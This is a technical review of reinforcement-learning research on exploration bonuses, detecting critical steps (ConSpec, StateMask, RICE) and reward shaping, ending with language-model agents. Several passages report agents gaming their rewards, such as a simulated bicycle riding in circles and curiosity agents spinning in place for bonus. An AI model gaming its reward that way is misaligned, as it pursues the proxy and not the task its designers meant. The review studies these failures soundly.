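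DoWhaM needs no detector from earlier mazes. Its counts carry over from one maze to the next because the actions stay the same even when every layout is new. On eight MiniGrid tasks, agents using DoWhaM generally learned faster than agents using bonuses based on visit counts or curiosity. They also solved the hardest task, which requires moving balls out of doorways and finding keys hidden in boxes. In the MultiRoom task with twelve large rooms, where there is little to do except open doors, DoWhaM only matched the best alternative.

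The difference was clearest when Seurin and colleagues removed the environment's reward. In a maze with a locked room, DoWhaM agents found the key, entered the room and picked up the ball inside in 7 per cent of episodes. Agents with the other bonuses did so in less than 0.6 per cent. These agents often tried to pick things up, but seldom when an object was in front of them.

One maze had a floor whose colours changed every episode. Agents with the other bonuses stayed in the coloured area, while DoWhaM agents went on to the boxes and keys. An irrelevant feature can therefore distort an exploration bonus as well as a policy. DoWhaM has a similar weakness, since random changes in the observation can make useless actions seem effective. It could also reward actions that work but achieve nothing. When Seurin and colleagues filled rooms with balls, all the methods did worse, but only DoWhaM still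 reached the exit consistently in the most cluttered version.

These tests measured learning. Each episode used a new maze from the generator the agents were training on, so they could not succeed by memorising one layout. The experiments did not include a zero-shot test on a different kind of maze.

### Recent comparisons

More recent work helps explain why the choice of baseline matters so much in generated mazes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* that a bonus based on all past episodes is a poor measure of what is new in the current maze. One such bonus, based on prediction errors, was almost useless in their eight MiniGrid tasks. Their method, ETD, rewards the agent for reaching states that are many steps away from everything it has visited in the current episode. In the hardest task, ETD learned about twice as fast as NovelD, the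 best alternative, which depends heavily on counting visits within an episode. NovelD also failed completely in a key-and-door maze when random noise made every observation unique.

The form of the observation can change which bonus works best. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compared four bonuses in MiniGrid. Counting visits worked best when the agent received a compact code for each cell, but poorly in most tasks when it received colour images. Agents that started from skills learned without rewards, by a method related to IR-VIC, did worse than agents with no bonus.

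Curiosity bonuses can also become less useful as mazes grow. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026), a standard curiosity bonus helped PPO in MultiRoom mazes with three and four rooms, but gave almost no advantage with six. The agent earned much of the bonus by turning on the spot, which changes what it sees without moving it. PPO still solved the six-room mazes with a version of the bonus designed to reward learning progress instead.

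None of these three comparisons included a bonus for decision states, so they do not show whether InfoBot or IR-VIC would improve on the newer methods.

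## ConSpec: a reward for critical steps, tested with new objects and a new room

InfoBot's detector looks for places where the goal affects the agent's choice. In *Contrastive Retrospection*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced ConSpec, a method that looks for critical steps by comparing successful episodes with failed ones. It gives the agent a bonus for doing things that its successes have in common and its failures lack. They tested the trained agent with objects of a new colour and in a room with different walls and floor.

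### Learning what successes share

ConSpec builds on the search for bottleneck states, but it allows different states to count as the same critical step. If a task requires a flat object, picking up a box and picking up a table both count, although they look different. ConSpec therefore learns a small set of prototypes, each a list of numbers that represents one critical step and can match many different observations. An encoder turns every observation into a list of the same length. ConSpec measures how well an observation matches a prototype by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

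ConSpec runs alongside an ordinary training method, which was PPO in most of the experiments. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes, usually 16, with its current policy.
2. ConSpec puts episodes that earned a reward into a memory of successes and the others into a memory of failures. Each memory holds 16 episodes, and new ones replace the oldest.
3. ConSpec calculates how well every observation matches every prototype.
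4. The agent receives a bonus for good matches on top of the environment's reward, and PPO updates the policy.
5. ConSpec adjusts the encoder and prototypes to separate the successes from the failures more clearly.

Let $m_{ikt}$ be the match between prototype *i* and the observation at step *t* of episode *k*. With *H* prototypes and memories $\mathcal{S}$ (successes) and $\mathcal{F}$ (failures), the last step reduces the loss

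$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{H}\left[\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{S}}\Big|1-\max_t m_{ikt}\Big|+\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{F}}\Big|\max_t m_{ikt}\Big|\right]+\frac{\alpha}{H}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{S}}D_k$$

Only a prototype's best match in each episode counts. The success term falls as that match approaches 1, and the failure term falls as it approaches 0. The diversity term $D_k$, weighted by α = 0.2, is large when several prototypes have their best matches at the same step, so it pushes them towards different steps.

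Suppose a prototype's best matches are 0.9 and 0.8 in two successes, and 0.3 and 0.1 in two failures. The success term is the average gap between the success matches and 1, which is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. The failure term is the average of the failure matches, which is (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.20. The total is 0.35 before the diversity term.

Sun and colleagues argue that looking back from success is easier than predicting it. For example, an agent early in training might need to collect four keys and pick up each one half the time, independently of the others. Picking up the first key raises its chance of success only from 1 in 16 to 1 in 8, which is a weak signal, but every successful episode includes that key. ConSpec can also learn each key separately, without working out how the keys combine.

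An agent can complete a critical step and still fail. Once it always picks up the first key but still misses the others, its failures also contain that step, and the failure term starts to push the prototype away from it. To prevent this, ConSpec stops updating a prototype's memories once the prototype has clearly separated successes from failures for 25 updates in a row. Sun and colleagues found that agents learned a task with several keys equally well with and without this safeguard.

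The bonus at step *t* is

$$r_t^{\text{int}}=\lambda R\sum_{i=1}^{H} m_{it}$$

where *R* is the typical size of the task's reward and λ sets the strength of the bonus. A prototype contributes only when its match is higher than at any of the three steps before or after, and matches below a threshold of 0.6 don't count. With λ = 0.5 and *R* = 1, a match of 0.9 is worth 0.45.

### Choosing an object for later

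The main test of transfer used a 3D task called OrangeTree. The agent starts in a room with two objects, one flat (such as a box or table) and one round or spiky (such as a ball), and can pick up one of them. It then spends 40 steps in a waiting room where nothing happens before entering a room with an orange tree. Picking an orange earns a reward of 10, but the agent can reach the oranges only by standing on a flat object. The episode lasts 65 steps, so the agent chooses an object, which decides the outcome, long before it can earn the reward.

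PPO alone, PPO with Synthetic Returns, and an agent using CURL all failed to learn the task, while PPO with ConSpec came close to the maximum reward. Synthetic Returns learns to predict later rewards from past states and gives a bonus for states that predict them. CURL trains the encoder to produce similar representations for altered versions of the same image. Each result covers ten training runs.

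To see what ConSpec had learned, Sun and colleagues looked at the moments in successful episodes that best matched each prototype. One prototype consistently matched the moment when the agent had picked up a flat object, whether a box or a table, regardless of colour. These examples came only from successful episodes, so they don't show how often the prototype would also match a ball.

### Black objects

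The flat objects were magenta, blue, red, green, yellow or peach in training and black in the test. The prototype still matched the moment when the agent picked them up, and the agent solved the task with no further training.

The prototype is less directly responsible for the agent's success than Sun and colleagues suggest. A bonus affects behaviour only by changing the policy during training, and in a zero-shot test the policy is fixed. Recognising a black table as worth a bonus therefore cannot help the agent choose it, unless the policy and the detector share an encoder. In the multi-key tasks described below, they had separate encoders to prevent interference. If the same was true in OrangeTree, the policy must have generalised to black objects by itself. The bonus would still deserve some credit, because the agent learned the task only with its help.

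No other agent had learned the original task, so there was no competent agent to compare with. A useful comparison would be an agent trained with a handwritten bonus for flat objects, or one that had learned an easier version without the waiting room. If either agent also coped with black objects, the varied colours in training would explain the result, rather than ConSpec's way of finding critical steps.

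Colour was also irrelevant in this task. Flat objects came in six colours, so no single colour could identify them. A seventh colour is a milder change than the one in the door maze, where colour predicted the right route throughout training.

### A room with pink walls

The second test kept the task but changed the room from grey walls and a blue floor to pink walls and a green floor. The prototypes again matched the critical steps, but the policy did not transfer. Sun and colleagues then trained the PPO part of the agent in the new room for up to 20 gradient steps, leaving ConSpec unchanged. The agent came close to the maximum reward, which showed few-shot transfer.

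The difference between the detector and the policy resembles the result in the door maze, where the unfiltered agent's encoder still registered the door's position but its decision part failed. The detector may have done better because successes and failures in training had the same background, so relying on the background would not have helped separate them.

The fast recovery is promising, but it has two possible explanations. The unchanged detector's bonuses could have guided the agent in the new room, or the old policy may have needed only a small adjustment, which the agent could have learned from the environment's own reward. Retraining the same agent in the new room without the bonus would distinguish between them. Sun and colleagues instead compared the ConSpec agent with PPO, Synthetic Returns and CURL agents, which had never mastered the task in the original room.

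### Several keys

Sun and colleagues' other experiments measure learning speed, not transfer. In a small grid world, the agent had to collect up to four keys, with a wait of 85 steps after each, before leaving through the final door. ConSpec learned every version quickly, and different prototypes matched different keys. Four other methods, including Synthetic Returns, succeeded with one key but failed as the number grew. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, ConSpec began to learn from as few as two successful episodes. It needs those successes for comparison, so it cannot help an agent that never reaches the reward by chance.

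### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A badly designed bonus can teach an agent to collect the bonus instead of doing the task. In a 1998 study, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. It assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to each state and pays the agent for changes in potential:

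$$r_t^{\text{int}}=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

The agent earns a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential but has to pay it back if it returns. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a bicycle on a short track. Each move costs 1, the goal is on the right, and there is no discounting. These are the rewards for moving right and then back again:

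| Bonus | Move right | Move back left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 for each move right | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Potential rises by 3 with each step right | +2 | −4 | −2 |

An agent given the simple bonus earns more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. The potential removes this incentive, because going back and forth then loses the agent as much reward as it would without any bonus.

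The same cancellation occurs over a whole episode. Each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t^{\text{int}}=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential at the end is always zero, the bonuses add up to the same total whatever the agent does, because the agent cannot change its starting state. The best policies therefore stay the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, only bonuses of this form are guaranteed not to change the best policies.

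Sun and colleagues tried a version of ConSpec based on this idea:

$$r_t^{\text{int}}=\lambda R\sum_{i=1}^{H}\big(\gamma\, m_{i,t}-m_{i,t-1}\big)$$

Suppose λ = 0.5, *R* = 1 and γ = 0.99. If a match rises from 0 to 1 when the agent picks up a key and falls back to 0 at the next step, the agent first receives 0.495 and then loses 0.5. Because the loss comes one step later, it is discounted to 0.495 and exactly cancels the gain. This version also learned the multi-key tasks quickly. But the OrangeTree experiments used the simpler bonus, which has no such guarantee. That probably did little harm, because the agent could pick up only one object per episode and had little opportunity to collect extra bonuses.

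### Why this cannot settle which goal to pursue

The guarantee limits how the bonus can help transfer. In CoinRun's training levels, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earn the same reward, so a policy that is best for either goal is best for both. A bonus that preserves the set of best policies therefore cannot make the coin-seeking policy better than the one that runs right. This is an inference from the theorem, and none of these studies tested it.

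Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, state the requirement in a form that makes the problem easy to see. Let $V_{\text{total}}^{\pi}$ be the expected return of policy π including the bonus. For any two policies $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ that are optimal without the bonus, a bonus that preserves them both must satisfy

$$V_{\text{total}}^{\pi_1^*}(s,t)=V_{\text{total}}^{\pi_2^*}(s,t) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and time } t$$

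If the two policies tie before the bonus, they still tie after it.

The bonus could still influence which of the tied policies the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for several learning methods, adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect as starting with different value estimates. Different starting estimates can lead an agent to a different one of several equally good policies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this will be the policy the agent's designers intended.

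ConSpec's simpler bonus can break the tie because it doesn't have to preserve the best policies. Whether it breaks the tie correctly depends on what its prototypes have learned to recognise.

### How a detector can inherit a misleading cue

A comparison of successes and failures can rule out a cue only if the cue sometimes appears in one without the other. A simplified version of OrangeTree shows this. Suppose there are two successes and two failures, and every match is either 1 or 0. The table gives the sum of the success and failure terms for three possible prototypes:

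| What the prototype detects | Flat and round objects each come in red and blue | All flat objects are red, all round ones blue |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a flat object | 0 | 0 |
| Picking up a red object | 1 | 0 |
| Being in the waiting room | 1 | 1 |

With mixed colours, the red prototype matches one success and one failure, so its loss is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and training favours the flat prototype. In the last column, red and flatness always occur together, so both prototypes have a loss of zero and training does not favour flatness. The red prototype would fail on black objects. The waiting room appears in every episode, so ConSpec can reject it in either case.

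The same applies to a coin that is always beside a wall. Successful agents reach both the coin and the wall, while agents that die earlier miss both, so a coin prototype and a wall prototype would have equal losses. The diversity term would not help, since it discourages two prototypes from matching the same moment. ConSpec might then reward the agent for reaching the wall, which would strengthen the habit that fails when the coin moves. This is also an inference, because Sun and colleagues did not test ConSpec on CoinRun or on a version of OrangeTree with a misleading colour.

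The problem is probably worse when there are few successes. Two successful episodes can share many accidental features, and ConSpec can reject those features only if they also appear in failures.

More varied training data would help ConSpec correct itself, but someone has to supply that data. Suppose 2 of the 16 stored failures come from levels where the agent reached the wall but missed a coin placed elsewhere. A wall prototype then has a loss of at least 2/16 = 0.125, while a perfect coin prototype still has a loss of zero.

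Even a correct detector could do harm in Keys and Chests if it gave a fixed bonus for every key, because the agent would then have a direct incentive to hoard keys. A potential-based bonus would remove that incentive but not necessarily the habit, since hoarding has almost no downside in the training mazes.

### Do bonuses distort behaviour in practice?

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, measured how much a bonus changes the way an agent plays. They trained PPO agents in MiniGrid mazes with a bonus for rarely visited states, for unpredictable actions (the "entropy" bonus) or for curiosity. Most of the mazes were ones that an agent could learn without a bonus, so there was normal behaviour to compare with. For each trained agent, they recorded how often it visited each cell and calculated

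$$\text{divergence}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{cells}}\lvert S-S'\rvert$$

where *S* and *S′* are the numbers of visits by agents with and without the bonus, and *N* is the number of steps. A value of 0 means that the two agents visited the same cells equally often, and 2 means that they had no cell in common.

They also combined each bonus with generalised reward matching (GRM), which Forbes (2024) introduced in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* as a way to preserve the best policies. GRM lets the agent keep a bonus for a while and then deducts an equivalent amount.

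| Bonus | Door and key | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare states | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Rare states, with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Entropy, with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Curiosity, with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

All the bonuses changed behaviour, sometimes for the worse. In the four-room maze, every agent with an unmodified bonus earned less on average than the agent without one. The entropy and curiosity agents spent too long searching rooms and seldom found the goal. In the two-door maze, the entropy agent had to open both doors, but it learned to open the red one and apparently ignored the blue one.

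But a changed policy isn't always worse. In the small door-and-key maze, agents without a bonus failed in two of ten runs, while those with the bonus for rare states always succeeded. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues judged from maps of the agents' movements that the bonuses mostly led to policies closer to the best one. The table also doesn't compare two agents trained separately without a bonus, so some of the divergence may be ordinary variation between runs.

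GRM made the agent behave more like one trained without a bonus in only 5 of the 12 comparisons. This does not contradict the theory, because the theory is about optimal policies, and an agent may not have learned one when training stops. All three bonuses reward exploration, so the results are only indirect evidence about a bonus for critical steps.

Modifying a bonus so that it preserves the best policies can even slow learning. Forbes and colleagues tested several methods of doing this in Montezuma's Revenge, using a bonus for unfamiliar states, and all the earlier methods did worse than the unmodified bonus. With the method that deducts all the bonuses at the end of the episode, the agent never earned any reward. Because of discounting, the deduction has to be larger the later it comes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction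 of about 23,000 at the end.

Their own method, ADOPS, uses the critic's estimates to detect when the bonus would alter which actions are best, and changes the bonus only in those cases. ADOPS did better than the earlier methods, and a version that phased in the correction during training also beat the unmodified bonus. These results are evidence that a bonus can be safe and useful in training, but they don't address changed environments because the agents played the same game throughout.

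### Later work on similar ideas

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of ConSpec's transfer tests or a direct successor to the method. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025), by two of ConSpec's authors, studies a related problem. Two agents shared one key, and each had to drop it after use for the other to succeed, but neither could tell whether the other had dropped it for them. In the basic version, every method tested earned the shared reward less often than agents that acted at random. The paper did not test ConSpec, but its task shows that a critical step can be missing from what an agent observes, in which case a detector would have nothing to match.

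*WorldGuide* (2026) also rewards robots that follow instructions for staying on the successful side of a boundary between success and failure. On one set of simulated tasks, this reward raised the success rate to about 86 per cent, compared with 81 to 83 per cent for rewards based on similarity to the goal or on a model trained only on successes. Those two alternatives were no better than chance at telling successes from failures. These results support ConSpec's use of failures as well as successes, but not the claim that the resulting detector transfers.

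*TrajEvolve* (2026) finds necessary steps by replaying a successful episode with one step removed and checking whether the agent still succeeds. In one household task from ALFWorld, an agent looked in two wrong drawers before it found, cleaned and delivered an object. Removing any of the last six steps made the task fail, while the four steps spent on the drawers were unnecessary and received no credit.

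Such a test can rule out a step that accompanies success without causing it, whereas comparing episodes may not. It still would not show whether success depends on the coin or the wall, because an agent that skips the last stretch of the level misses both. Its results also may not hold in a new environment. Searching the drawers was unnecessary only because the replay already contained the route to the object, and in an unfamiliar house the agent would have to search again.

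## Finding the critical moments of a trained agent and practising from them

ConSpec learns to recognise critical steps while the agent is still learning the task. Other methods start with a trained agent that has stopped improving, work out which moments in its episodes decided the outcome, and have it practise from those moments. Researchers have tested these methods almost entirely in the environments where the agents trained, so there is little evidence about how they affect performance in changed environments.

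### Predicting the outcome from video

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, introduced the Deep State Identifier. It needs only videos of an agent's episodes and the return from each, without a record of the agent's actions. One network, *G*, predicts the return from the frames. A second, the detector *D*, gives each frame a number between 0 and 1, and together these numbers form a mask over the episode. The detector minimises

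$$L_D=\lambda_1\,\ell\big(G(s\odot D(s)),y\big)+\lambda_2\lVert D(s)\rVert_1-\lambda_3\,\ell\big(G(s\odot(1-D(s))),y\big)$$

Here *s* is the sequence of frames, *y* is the true return, ℓ is the prediction error, and the λs are weights. The first term favours masks whose kept frames predict the return well, and the second penalises every frame kept. The last term favours masks whose discarded frames predict the return badly, so that no important frame is left out.

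The researchers first compared the detector with human judgement. In a six-room maze, an agent had to find a key, open a locked door and pick up a ball. People labelled the critical frames, such as those just before the agent picked up the key. The detector scored 80 per cent on F1, which combines the share of labelled frames it found with the share of its choices that were correct. But a detector trained on the first term alone scored 69 per cent by marking every frame as critical, so this is not a demanding test.

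A stronger check is to interfere with the agent at the chosen moments. In Pong, disturbing its actions in the 30 highest-ranked states lowered its win rate by 78 percentage points. With EDGE, an earlier method that also uses the agent's actions, the drop was 65 points. Liu and colleagues then attacked agents that the detector had never seen. These are the changes in win rate, in percentage points:

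| How the new agent differed | 30 random states | Detector trained on one agent | Detector trained on several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | −63 | −31 | −85 |
| Length of training | −50 | −31 | −84 |
| Network design | −50 | −40 | −77 |

When tested on a new agent, the detector trained on only one agent did worse than choosing states at random, even though the game had not changed. This fits the Frozen T-Maze results, since one agent's habits give a narrow view of what matters. Training the detector on videos of several agents fixed the problem.

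The detector also helped to train a DQN agent in Seaquest. DQN can add up the rewards from several steps before relying on its own value estimate for the rest. Ending the sum at the most critical state within five steps, instead of always summing five, raised the return from 1,987 to 4,147. However, summing a random number of steps from one to five gave 3,250, so more than half of the gain did not depend on finding critical states.

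### Replacing actions at random

A frame can predict the return without being a moment when the agent's choice matters. In Pong, a ball that has already passed the paddle predicts a lost point, but it is too late to do anything about it. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, test the choice itself. They train a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether the agent follows its policy or takes a random action. With η for expected return, the aim is

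$$\min\,\lvert\eta(\text{masked agent})-\eta(\text{original agent})\rvert$$

while randomising at least a set share of the steps. Steps where the mask leaves the agent alone count as critical. In Pong, the agent can move freely while the ball flies towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach its own paddle.

Over ten games, randomising the agent's actions at the steps rated unimportant changed the return by 5.2 per cent on average and 15 per cent at most. The researchers also attacked the agents at the 10 per cent of steps rated most critical. In Pong, this lowered the win rate by 85 percentage points, compared with 63 when EDGE chose the steps. When the steps were chosen by two methods that use the agent's value estimates, the win rate fell by 0.4 and 36 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such estimates barely differ between neighbouring states, which makes them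 a poor guide to when a choice matters.

StateMask can miss a good move and a mistake in the same episode if their effects on the return cancel out. The critical states it found were also much less useful for training than for attacks. When the researchers restarted agents from these states and continued training, win rates in four games rose by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points.

### Restarting from a mixture of states

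Many of the same researchers developed a better way to use the restarts. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, begin each round of further training in one of two ways. With probability *p*, they run the old policy for an episode, find its most critical state with a simplified StateMask, and reset the simulator to that state. Otherwise, the agent starts in the ordinary way. It then continues with PPO and a bonus for unfamiliar states:

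$$r_t=r_t^{\text{env}}+\lambda\lVert f(s_{t+1})-\hat f(s_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

The network *f* has fixed random weights, and $\hat f$ learns to predict its output. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the agent revisits them. This encourages wider exploration, which can also help with transfer.

The mixture is meant to prevent overfitting to the critical states. An agent that always starts in the middle of an episode gets no practice at reaching that point, and training can overwrite what it used to do there. The clearest example comes from a security task, in which an agent alters a malicious file until a detector no longer flags it. Each success rate covers 500 test runs:

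| Further training | Test starts from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary states | 33.8% |
| Ordinary starts | Ordinary states | 38.8% |
| Critical states only | Critical states | 50.8% |
| Critical states only | Ordinary states | 36.2% |
| Mixture | Ordinary states | 58.4% |
| Mixture and exploration bonus | Ordinary states | 68.2% |

The agent's actions support this explanation. It originally made almost all its alterations using one method. After training only from critical states, it made nearly all of them using another, and after training on the mixture, it used both methods.

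### What the guarantee assumes

Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on how far the refined policy π′ falls short of the best policy π\* from the ordinary starting states ρ. Writing *p* for the share of critical states in the mixture, the last step of their proof gives

$$V^{\pi^*}(\rho)-V^{\pi'}(\rho)\le\frac{\epsilon}{p\,(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{d^{\hat\pi}(s)}$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the share of time that policy π spends in state *s*, with later steps counting for less. The policy $\hat\pi$ is one that would visit states as often as the mask selects them. The ratio is large if the best policy often visits states that the mask rarely selects. The number ε limits how much the refined policy could still gain, on average, from changing a single action.

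The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The trained agent must already visit every state that the best policy visits, and random actions must be no better on average than its own. The argument that critical states work better than random ones also assumes that a policy with a higher return covers the best policy's states at least as well as one with a lower return. The paper verifies this in a two-state example, but it can fail in larger environments. For example, an agent that settles on a decent route may earn a higher return than one that wanders, yet never see the best route.

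The bound is also loose. With ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99, *p* = 0.5 and a ratio of 2, it allows a shortfall of 40, while the highest possible return is 100 if rewards are at most 1. It tightens as *p* approaches 1, where training starts only from critical states, so it cannot explain why ordinary starts help. The evidence for including them is experimental, with a *p* of 0.25 or 0.5 generally working best.

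The first assumption fails in Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The trained agent had barely left its starting point, so the critical states did not help and RICE did no better than the exploration bonus alone.

### Critical states against random ones

To measure what the choice of states adds, Cheng and colleagues also ran RICE with restarts from randomly chosen states in the old policy's episodes. The mixture and the exploration bonus stayed the same. Higher scores are better throughout:

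| Task | Before | Continued PPO | Critical states only | RICE, random states | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d (robot) | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher (robot) | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
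| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Altering malicious files | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

In the four robot tasks, random restarts achieved between 86 and 94 per cent of RICE's gain, so identifying critical states added little. It mattered much more in the other four tasks, where random restarts achieved at most 42 per cent of the gain and made the agent worse in network defence. One possible reason is that a robot has to make precise movements at nearly every step, while a driver's success may depend on a single lane change.

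Training only from critical states made the agent worse than before in network defence and driving, which supports the concern about overfitting. The evidence from the file-altering task is less clear than the earlier example suggested. In this larger comparison, training only from critical states worked about as well as continuing PPO, and results varied by seven to nine points between runs.

The mask also revealed a mistake in that task's reward. The agent sometimes made the same alteration several times and received a similar reward each time, but the mask rated only the first as important. After the researchers corrected the reward, a newly trained agent succeeded 72 per cent of the time, a bigger improvement than RICE had achieved with the faulty reward.

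### Asking a language model which states matter

A mask network takes time to train, and a language model can replace it. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Yan and Yang, 2025) converts an agent's episodes into text and prompts GPT-4o to pick out the critical states. Its method, ULTRA, then prompts GPT-4o for a better action in each of these states and for a reward that scores what the agent did. PPO uses both to train the agent further.

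In Hopper, ULTRA raised the return from 3,572 to 3,987, while RICE reached 3,756. Choosing better states accounted for less than half of this advantage. A version that used only the language model's rewards scored 3,891 with states chosen by GPT-4o and 3,802 with states chosen by StateMask. For Pong, the researchers also explained in the prompt when a state should count as critical, so some of the knowledge came from them.

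### The same environment in training and test

None of the tests of the Deep State Identifier, StateMask, RICE or ULTRA deliberately changed the layout, appearance, rules or goal after training. The closest tests applied the Deep State Identifier to new agents, but in the same version of Pong. It is therefore unknown whether these detectors would find the critical moments in a new maze, or whether an agent that had practised from such moments would do better there.

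RICE may not help agents cope with changed environments, because it takes its restart states from the old policy's own episodes, which can contain the same misleading correlations. In Key2Door, for example, the trained agent almost always reaches the door with the key, so it would rarely learn from restarts there what to do without the key. In ordinary CoinRun levels, every restart would still have the coin at the right-hand end. The exploration bonus might lead the agent to more varied situations, but it could not change the coin's position.

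A direct test would be to train agents separately with RICE, random restarts and continued PPO, then compare them in changed environments. With ULTRA, a language model could also read a description of the new environment and choose new critical states for it. ULTRA's lookup table of suggested actions would be less useful there, because it works only when the agent reaches a state already in the table.

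### Choosing which turns of a language-model agent to train

Similar methods now train language-model agents, whose episodes consist of turns such as a web search or a call to a software tool. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, look for critical steps in failed episodes. A stronger model suggests other actions, and the original agent continues the episode from the most promising ones. A step counts as critical only if the agent then succeeds.

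Training on these steps, which made up only 16 per cent of the total, raised the agent's score on 103 research questions to 49.5 per cent, a relative gain of 37 per cent. It beat the other training methods by at least five percentage points, including one that trained on every step. The test questions were new, but the agent used the same software framework as in training.

*PivotRL* (2026), from NVIDIA, selects turns where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Its training method compares several attempts at the same turn, so the agent learns nothing when they all get the same reward. This happened at 71 per cent of randomly chosen turns. After training on tasks such as coding and web search, agents' scores in other fields, including mathematics and science questions, rose by 0.2 points on average, while agents trained to imitate the same demonstrations lost 9.5 points. These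 results show that the agents kept their existing skills, but do not show whether they could handle a changed version of the task. According to the paper's theory, the agents kept these skills because the reward accepts any suitable action, rather than because of how the turns were chosen.

Mixed results do not always mean that a turn is worth training. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, separate two sources of variation in the reward *z* after action *a* in situation *x*:

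$$\text{Var}(z\mid x)=\text{Var}_a\big(\mathbb{E}[z\mid x,a]\big)+\mathbb{E}_a\big[\text{Var}(z\mid x,a)\big]$$

Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions. The variance in success is 0.25 whether one action always succeeds and the other always fails, or each succeeds half the time because of later events. The choice explains all of the variance in the first case and none of it in the second. To tell these cases apart, the researchers hold each action fixed and replay what follows several times.

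They tested this on tasks where a tool the agent needs is missing at first. The agent should wait for a message that the tool is available, then use it. For Google's Gemma model, the method selected the reply after that message. Training that reply raised the success rate from 14 to 28.3 per cent, while training the earlier one lowered it to 9.5 per cent. For another model, Nemotron, training the earlier reply raised the rate by 4.4 points, so the best turn to train may depend on the agent as well as the task.

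Chen and colleagues also tested a small change to the environment, replacing the usual announcement with "I adjusted things on my end", which does not mention tools. On 200 tasks, one of the trained agents scored 22.5 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent before training. The gain of 13 points was the same as with the usual wording, so what the agent had learned carried over. But they report this test only for an agent trained on the selected reply, so it does not show whether selecting the right turn improves transfer.

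## Language-model agents trained in one environment and tested in others

Rewording one message changes an agent's environment only slightly, but a language-model agent may also have to move from shopping on a website to running a laboratory experiment, where the observations, actions and goal are all new. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning perform after such moves in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. Other researchers have rewarded or corrected the decisive steps in an agent's attempts, but have mostly tested the resulting agents on tasks similar to the training tasks.

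### Four text environments

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, in one of four text environments and tested it in the others. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that matches a request. In Sokoban, it pushes a box onto a target in a 6-by-6 grid, and a box pushed into a corner is stuck. The other two environments are ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. A typical ScienceWorld task is to find out whether a substance conducts electricity.

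They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method for language models. The agent attempts each task several times, here eight, and the method compares the attempts. If attempt *i* earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't distinguish an attempt's good actions from its bad ones. If all eight attempts fail, the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from that task.

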